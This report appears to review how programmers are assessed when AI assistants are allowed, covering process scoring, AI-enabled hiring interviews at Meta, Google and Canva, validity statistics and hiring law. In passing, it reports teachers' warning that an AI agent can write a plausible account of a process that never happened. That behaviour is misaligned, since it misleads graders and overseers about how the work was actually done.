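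Some organisations responded by relying on a longer record of work. A mentor who has watched someone fix problems and respond to comments for months needs to rely less on the proposal. According to OpenAstronomy's *Google Summer of Code, open proposals and claims of plagiarism* (2026), the organisation already considered the proposal the least important part of an application. Other organisations ask applicants to share their screens and write code live. Relying on a long record may favour people who can afford to work unpaid before applying, and live interviews take more of mentors' time.

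Mentors also had to check more once the work began. One described submissions of 5,000 lines whose authors expected a review within two days. Another ran extra tests whenever a contributor disclosed AI use and estimated that this added "maybe 20, 30%" to review time. One organisation left the programme because it could not cope with the extra work.

The amount of checking depended partly on the organisation's rule on AI use. If the organisation restricted AI-written code, mentors had to decide where the code came from, which they found almost impossible. If it required contributors to understand their code, mentors could ask why they had chosen a method and how they had tested it, and that conversation also taught the contributor something. Xing and colleagues prefer this second kind of rule, but they did not measure whether it reduces the total workload.

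The study shows how these problems arise but not how common they are. A mailing list tends to attract people with complaints, and the researchers did not interview any newcomers. The 20–30% figure is one mentor's estimate. Three of the six authors work at Google, which runs the programme.

### Objections and replies

People change their behaviour once they know it earns points. Participants could split up a task they would normally delegate whole, or run a test whose result they already know. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) found that brief instruction improved the prompts students wrote when asking an AI for tutoring. Its graders scored the prompts with a six-part rubric that the students never saw. But an employer who keeps using the same rubric cannot expect it to stay secret, and candidates who can pay for coaching will learn it first.

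Coaching does less harm if it teaches a useful habit, such as testing unusual cases, because the candidate becomes a better programmer even if the motive was to score points. Fabricated records are a bigger problem. Teachers at the workshop warned that an agent can write a plausible account of a process that never happened. One teacher had asked for videos because they seemed harder to generate, and found that students used AI to write the scripts. In the session on fairness, everyone who collected process records said they did not grade them. A record made by the organiser's own workspace is harder to invent than one the participant submits, but it can still miss the use of an assistant on another device.

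Good programmers also work in different ways. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 11,579 coding sessions in which developers rarely specified the whole task at the start and refined their requests as they went. Many of them would lose points under a rubric that rewards a complete plan before the first prompt. In Qiao and colleagues' sample, the four developers who did well on both tests and explanations spent 1.5% of their time looking at code. They mostly described what they wanted, watched the agent and tried out the application.

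An organiser can allow for different working styles by scoring what a behaviour achieved. Under "checking output", a participant might earn full points for any method that would have revealed a fault the organiser planted, such as reading the code, running a test or trying the application. Before using the rubric, the organiser should try it on programmers known to be good. If several of them score badly, the rubric probably rewards a particular style.

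Theo may also have been right to delegate everything. Suppose the agent's program is wrong 2% of the time, and a check that would catch every error takes 20 minutes. Checking saves time on average only if an undetected error would waste more than 20/0.02 = 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. In an ICPC-style contest, a rejected program adds 20 penalty minutes and the time needed to fix it, so Theo's choice makes sense. In a payroll system, the same error could take far more than 17 hours to correct.

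The evidence on delegation is mixed. *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025) cites an observational study in which developers who communicated more with their agent completed more tasks. But in the study by Qiao and colleagues, the developer who understood nothing passed more tests than the average of the four who did well on both measures. A fairer rubric would show participants how serious an error would be and reward checking that suits the risk. On a low-stakes task, participants who give a good reason for delegating everything should earn full points.

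Agents also leave less human activity to score. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* mentions another collection of 6,000 sessions in which agents used tools more than 355,000 times, or about 59 times per session, for example to run a command or edit a file. In the Japanese contest, one participant set up agents to read the problems, write the programs and submit them. That person made most of their decisions before the first submission, as did the winner of ISUCON2026. A grader could assess the instructions and tests that someone gave the agents, but a participant may have copied those too. Watching the screen does not show whether someone who keeps an agent's window open is reading it carefully.

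As agents do more, explanation and modification tasks may become more useful than activity records, because they still work when the participant has typed almost nothing. But these tasks test understanding after the event, so they can miss a participant's good judgement about when to step in.

Recording how participants work raises privacy concerns. A screen recording can capture private messages, and a chat log can include personal details or an employer's code. Akbar and colleagues report that some institutions cannot record remote exams because of European restrictions on biometric data. Organisers can reduce the risk by recording only the workspace they supply, telling participants what it saves, and deleting the record after any appeal.

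Process scores can also penalise people for a disability. Someone who uses a screen reader or dictation software will pause and edit differently, and a live explanation can be hard for a person who stammers or is working in a second language. Organisers can leave typing speed and pauses out of the score, offer written questions or extra time, and grade what people say instead of how fluently they say it. Written answers make it easier to use AI secretly, so organisers may need to supervise participants while they write.

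Unequal access to AI also affects these scores, because a better assistant can help someone write clearer plans and a more convincing account of their decisions. Teachers at the workshop saw this as a problem of validity as well as fairness, since a process score may partly measure what the participant could afford. Giving everyone the same assistant removes that advantage, but not the benefit of earlier practice.

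## Hiring interviews that supply an AI assistant, and whether they predict job performance

Since 2025, several technology companies have let candidates use an AI assistant in live interviews, mostly because their engineers use one at work. An interviewer who watches a candidate work can judge more than the finished program. Nobody appears to have published evidence on whether people who do well in these interviews also do well once hired.

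### Meta's interview

Meta first tried the format on its own staff, asking for volunteers for a "mock AI-enabled interview", according to internal messages that 404 Media saw. The company began using it with candidates in October 2025. The interview lasts 60 minutes and replaces one of the two coding interviews in the onsite stage. The other is still an algorithm problem without AI.

Most of the public details come from firms that coach candidates. In *Meta's AI-Enabled Coding Interview*, King draws on conversations with people who have taken the interview. King is a former Meta engineer who co-founded one of these firms, Hello Interview.

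Candidates work in a browser on an unfamiliar project of several files. They can switch between models on a fixed menu, which in King's account includes GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and some weaker models. All of these are now more than a year old, so the menu may have changed. The assistant can read the project but cannot edit it, so candidates have to write or paste every change themselves.

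Candidates first fix a bug, usually a simple one such as a wrong condition. Then they write the main feature, which takes at least about 120 lines. Finally, they have to speed up their solution because it is too slow on larger inputs. In one problem, some test files contain many short words and others contain fewer but longer ones, and each kind suits a different method. Candidates who explained this scored well even if they could not program both methods in time.

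Interviewers assess the same four things as in Meta's ordinary coding interviews: problem solving, code quality, verification and communication. Several people who did not finish the last phase still received offers.

In *Using AI in Meta's AI-assisted coding interview (with real prompts and examples)*, Wahome writes that Meta tells candidates in its preparation material that using AI is optional and does not affect the outcome. Wahome, who has worked at Meta, thinks this is not entirely true because AI makes candidates more productive. Both could be right if interviewers give no points for using the assistant, but someone who types 120 lines by hand has less time for the work that does earn points. King's unnamed source at Meta said that candidates should use AI but must show that they understand the code. One candidate got negative feedback for relying on it too heavily. Coaching firms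 that sell preparation for these interviews benefit if candidates believe that using AI well takes practice.

Several candidates told King that the assistant was much less helpful in the interview than in Meta's practice environment. One asked it to describe the code, which had revealed every bug when the candidate tried it elsewhere. In the interview, the assistant described what the code did but mentioned no bugs. Candidates suspect that Meta instructs the assistant not to point them out, although others noticed no difference. Weakening the assistant could make it easier to compare candidates, because the gap between their results shrinks as the AI gets better. But it would also make the interview less like the job, and realism was one of Meta's two stated reasons for the format, along with making cheating with AI less effective.

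The interview also isn't the same for every candidate. Some interviewers forbid AI while candidates look for the first bug, and others let candidates decide whether to use it. Meta has only about nine problems, according to an internal source whom King cites, and Hello Interview publishes the most common ones. Someone who has practised five of the nine has a 56% chance of getting a familiar one, so the result depends partly on whether the candidate prepared with that website.

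### Google and Canva

Google planned a narrower trial for the second half of 2026. *Google Is Testing a New Rule That Could Transform Job Interviews* (Shibu, 2026) summarises an internal document that Business Insider obtained. In a "code comprehension" interview, candidates read existing code, find its bugs and improve its performance with help from Google's assistant, Gemini. Interviewers assess how candidates write prompts, check the output and debug. Google confirmed the pilot, which covers junior and mid-level jobs in selected US teams.

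Google also planned to replace one traditional technical interview for early-career applicants with a session on open-ended engineering problems. *Google diz que fluência em IA agora é exigida em vagas* (Fraga, 2026) reports that by October, the company required AI fluency for software engineering jobs and was still testing Gemini in interviews. Google does not appear to have published results from the pilot.

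In June 2025, Canva, an Australian design software company, announced that it expected backend, frontend and machine-learning candidates to use AI in technical interviews. Newton explains in *Yes, You Can Use AI in Our Interviews. In fact, we insist* that nearly half of Canva's frontend and backend engineers used AI coding tools every day. Some candidates were already using AI secretly, and AI could answer Canva's old questions in seconds.

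Canva piloted an AI-assisted interview for backend and frontend jobs in place of one on algorithms and data structures. It also made the problems larger and vaguer. Instead of programming Conway's Game of Life, a well-known exercise with exact rules, a candidate might have to build a system to control take-offs and landings at a busy airport. The request doesn't specify how many runways there are or what happens in an emergency, so the candidate has to ask.

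Some Canva engineers worried that the company was replacing computer science with "vibe-coding sessions". Newton replies that candidates still need technical depth and must take responsibility for all their code. Hörnlund (2025), one of Canva's interviewers, writes in the guide *AI Interview Success* that candidates do badly when they concentrate on showing off their AI tools, add as many features as they can, or leave nearly everything to the AI.

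Canva's candidates use their own tools, as candidates can at Shopify and Rippling, according to Shibu. This lets them work as they normally do, but some will have better subscriptions than others. Meta and Google avoid this difference by supplying the tools.

Newton also reports that candidates with little AI experience often struggled because they "lacked the judgment to guide AI effectively". Canva is right to test for that judgement if it takes years to develop, but if a good programmer can learn it in the first month of a job, Canva is turning away people who would have done well. To find out, it would have to hire some of these candidates and track their performance. It instead recommends that candidates practise before the interview.

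### Employers that have changed less

Many employers still do not allow AI in interviews. In a 2026 survey by CoderPad, which sells the interview software that Meta uses, 34% of hiring leaders did not allow AI in interviews and assessments. Demir (2026), in *Coding Interviews Should Evaluate AI Collaboration*, cites the figure but warns against treating a vendor's survey as a precise measurement of the industry. *Interviewing in the age of AI* (2026) argues that most companies have kept their existing interviews and that employers should generally keep AI out of them. Datadog, a software company that supports thoughtful use of AI at work, limits it in interviews and may disqualify candidates who misuse it or fail to disclose it.

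The trading firm Jane Street has changed its interviews much more cautiously than Canva. Most of its engineers now use language models every day, but it titled its November 2026 announcement *Our software engineering interviews are changing (a little)*. Its interviews already depended less on the finished program than many others did. Jane Street avoids puzzles that depend on one clever idea and prefers open-ended problems, because it cares more about how a candidate works than about the final solution. Candidates have a technical interview by video and then work through coding problems with its engineers in person. Secret AI use is much harder in person, so Jane Street has less need to change its questions than a company that interviews remotely.

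McMurray (2026) reports in *How technical interviews for the most elite $850k quant finance jobs* that AI still seems to be taboo in interviews at many hedge funds and trading firms, but that other finance employers have begun to give candidates an assistant.

One manager at Anthropic, Rieseberg, has dropped the coding interview. *Hunger beats tenure* (Rieseberg, 2026) explains that the interview used to be a "weak but useful predictor" of success on Rieseberg's teams but no longer is, because Claude is now better at such exercises. Anthropic's company-wide guidelines in July 2025 barred AI from live interviews unless the company said otherwise (Fortune, 2025), and The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews* later reported the same rule. Anthropic's take-home test for performance engineers is an exception that allows AI.

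### Combining an interview with AI and one without

Meta gives candidates one coding interview with AI and one without, so it has a joint score and a solo score for each person. The supervised solo interview shows whether someone can choose a method and write correct code unaided. The AI interview shows how they read unfamiliar code, direct the assistant and check its work. These abilities overlap. King found that the candidates who panicked when the assistant gave wrong answers were those who had never practised without it.

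When a candidate does well in only one of the two interviews, the result is hard to interpret. Someone who does well alone and badly with AI may have little experience with the tool, or may find it hard to talk to an interviewer and an assistant at once, which several of King's candidates called the hardest part. Someone with the opposite results may have relied on the AI to solve the problem, or may be a capable engineer who no longer writes much code by hand. The two interviews also use different problems, so either pattern can arise by chance.

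An employer can reduce that uncertainty with a follow-up question. Demir suggests changing a requirement midway through the AI interview and asking the candidate to adapt the program and explain the consequences. The employer can also ask for part of the explanation without AI, so that a single session gives some evidence of what the candidate understands independently.

How an employer combines the two results also matters. Suppose a good candidate has an 80% chance of passing each interview, a weak one has a 30% chance, and the two results are independent. If candidates must pass both, 64% of good candidates and 9% of weak ones get through. An employer with plenty of applicants may accept rejecting 36% of the good ones. An employer with few applicants might do better to average the scores, so that a strong result in one interview can make up for a mediocre one in the other.

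Meta replaced one of its candidates' two solo interviews with one that supplies an AI assistant. This takes no extra time but leaves less evidence about solo ability. If one solo interview has a reliability of 0.5, for example, two similar ones together have a reliability of 2 × 0.5/(1 + 0.5), or about 0.67.

### How to test whether an interview predicts performance

The direct test of whether an interview predicts job performance is to record every candidate's score, hire some of the candidates, and after a year or so, correlate the hires' scores with a measure of their job performance. Researchers call this correlation the interview's predictive validity. A correlation of 1 would mean that scores predicted performance perfectly, and 0 would mean that they had no linear relationship with it.

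An employer sees only how the people it hired perform. Suppose eight people apply, and we know how well each would do in the job, from 1 (worst) to 8 (best).

| Applicant | Interview score | Job performance | Hired? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | No |
| B | 2 | 1 | No |
| C | 3 | 4 | No |
| D | 4 | 2 | No |
| E | 5 | 6 | Yes |
| F | 6 | 8 | Yes |
| G | 7 | 5 | Yes |
| H | 8 | 7 | Yes |

Across all eight candidates, the correlation between interview score and job performance is 0.76. This is an excellent interview, since each of the four people hired would do better than any of the four rejected. But among the four hired, the correlation is exactly zero, so an employer looking only at its own staff would conclude that the interview was useless.

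This distortion, called range restriction, arises because the people hired have similar scores. Rieseberg's remark that Anthropic's most impactful builders succeed regardless of how good they are at coding tests may partly reflect this. If those people had to pass such tests to join, their later success is weak evidence of how the people who failed would have done. Rieseberg's main argument, that Claude now does these exercises better, does not depend on this remark.

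Researchers can correct for range restriction if they know how much selection narrowed the scores. If r is the correlation among those hired, and U is the standard deviation of all applicants' scores divided by that of the hired applicants' scores, the estimated correlation among all applicants is

R = rU / √(1 − r² + r²U²)

Suppose an employer hires the top fifth of applicants on interview score. If applicants' scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, the scores of those hired have a standard deviation of about 4.7, so U, the ratio of the two, is about 2.1. A correlation of 0.2 between score and job performance among those hired then corresponds to about 0.4 among all applicants. The formula assumes that the relationship is linear and that the employer selected on this score alone. Employers who combine several interviews break the second assumption. Someone hired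 despite a poor AI interview probably did very well in another, which makes the AI interview look even less predictive among those hired.

A small company has too few hires to detect a weak correlation between interview scores and job performance. With 50 hires and an observed correlation of 0.2, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.45. The company would need about 194 hires to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true correlation of 0.2 from zero.

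Job performance is also hard to measure. Managers' ratings contain a lot of error. If their reliability is 0.5, even an interview that predicted lasting performance perfectly would correlate with them at only √0.5, or about 0.71. A manager who knows the interview scores may also give better ratings to people who scored well, which would make the interview look more accurate than it is.

An employer that already uses a solo interview needs to know how much adding an AI interview improves its predictions of job performance. Suppose scores on each interview correlate with performance at 0.3. If the two scores correlate with each other at 0.2, the best combination of them correlates with performance at 0.39. If they correlate with each other at 0.8, that figure is only 0.32, so the second interview adds almost nothing. Meta could measure the correlation between the two scores among its candidates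 without waiting for performance data.

### What research on hiring suggests

Two hiring methods that psychologists have studied for decades resemble an interview that supplies an AI assistant. In a work sample test, candidates do part of the job. In a structured interview, the interviewer asks everyone the same questions and scores the answers by fixed rules. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), Sackett, Zhang, Berry and Lievens concluded that earlier reviews had overcorrected for range restriction. They estimated lower validities than Schmidt and Hunter did in their influential 1998 review.

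The last column shows how well those hired would perform on average, based on the newer estimates, if an employer hired the top fifth of applicants by each method. Performance is in standard deviations above the average applicant.

| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Performance of those hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
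| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

The dispute is about studies that test existing employees instead of applicants. Earlier reviewers often assumed that selection narrowed the range of scores in these studies as much as it does when an employer uses the test to hire. Sackett and colleagues argued that the effect is usually much smaller, because the employer had not used the test to choose those employees. Oh, Le and Roth replied in 2023 that employers had still selected them in other ways, so uncorrected results understate how well a test predicts job performance. Sackett and colleagues answered that a correction requires a sound estimate of how much selection took place, which is not available for many older studies.

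Whoever is right, structured interviews predict job performance much better than unstructured ones, which matters for how employers run interviews with AI. Meta's interviewers work from common criteria but reportedly disagree about when candidates may use the assistant. Canva's candidates bring different tools, and each may interpret a deliberately vague problem differently. An employer can keep the vague problem and still decide in advance which clarifications to give and what a good answer must include.

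An interview that resembles the job may not predict performance in it. In older estimates, work samples predicted job performance only slightly better than structured interviews, and in newer estimates they do worse. The underlying studies cover many occupations and mostly predate AI assistants, so they cannot show how well a one-hour interview in which the candidate uses Gemini predicts a programmer's later work.

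### Evidence on interviews that allow AI

No employer or researcher appears to have published a correlation between scores in interviews that allow AI and later performance in programming jobs. Newton writes that Canva's interviews provide "strong predictive signals about candidate performance" but gives no figures and does not explain how Canva measured performance. Canva was still calling the format a pilot with early results, so it had probably had little time to see how its hires performed. Demir, who supports these interviews, does not know whether they predict long-term performance better than the old ones and thinks employers should measure this.

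Anthropic has slightly more evidence, because Hume reported a correlation between candidates' puzzle scores and their past work. But this doesn't show that the scores predict performance after hiring, and the puzzles were a take-home test rather than an interview. Elicit, which has rebuilt its interviews around AI agents, admits that they do not yet explicitly measure all the qualities it wants in an engineer.

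Studies of how people work with AI offer only indirect support for the idea that these interviews predict job performance. Computer science knowledge predicted how well students in Zurich built applications with AI, which is a reason to keep testing that knowledge. But the students were not applying for jobs, and the researchers measured their knowledge and their performance within a short period. Building an application in one sitting also does not show how well a programmer will maintain code, agree on requirements and help colleagues over several years.

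Even a good study could soon be out of date. Someone interviewed in October 2025 might have used GPT-5 to write one function at a time, but could now spend much of the working day supervising agents. If the interview scores failed to predict performance, the interview might have been poor or the job might have changed. Elicit expects that understanding the code may one day matter much less for engineers, which would make one of the main skills these interviews test less important.

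An employer could still learn a lot within a year. It could give every applicant the new interview for a while, but continue to hire by its existing methods and keep the new scores from managers. Because the scores would not affect hiring, they would vary more among those hired, and their correlation with job performance would need less correction. The trial would take an extra hour of each applicant's and interviewer's time, and only a large company such as Google or Meta could easily run it on the scale needed.

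### Legal duties

Employers also have legal reasons to collect this evidence. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers tests that reject a disproportionate share of people of one race or sex, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. The employer must then show that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The Supreme Court established this principle in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971.

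As a rule of thumb, federal guidelines from 1978 treat a group's pass rate as a warning sign if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If 50% of men and 35% of women pass an interview, the ratio is 0.7, so the employer should be ready to justify the interview. An interview that rewards experience with AI tools could produce such a gap if one group has had less access to them at work or in education.

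Under the guidelines, an employer can justify a test by showing that it correlates with job performance or that its content represents important parts of the job. Canva could therefore use its argument about realism in a legal defense before it has performance data, but it would need a proper analysis of what its engineers do. An April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give cases about unintended discrimination low priority, but it did not change the statute, so rejected candidates can still sue.

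Further rules apply when software scores candidates. HackerRank, which sells hiring tests, now has an AI interviewer called Chakra that lets candidates use AI and assesses how they work with it. McMurray reports that Chakra conducted more than 500,000 interviews during testing. Since 2023, New York City has required an independent bias audit and notice to candidates before employers use tools that largely replace human judgement in hiring. California's discrimination rules have explicitly covered automated hiring systems since October 2025. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned uses of AI in hiring that have a discriminatory effect and has required employers to tell candidates when they use AI.

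The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes AI systems for evaluating job candidates as high-risk. Suppliers must manage risks, document how the systems work and make human oversight possible, and employers must assign competent people to oversee them. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. The Act's ban on using AI to infer emotions in the workplace, which the Commission interprets as covering recruitment, has applied since February 2025. EU data protection law also limits when employers can reject candidates by a fully automated decision.

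These rules on automated scoring cover AI that judges candidates. They probably don't cover an assistant that only helps candidates write code, as in Meta's interview, as long as a person does the assessing. They are much more likely to apply if the employer uses software to score the candidate's prompts from the chat log.
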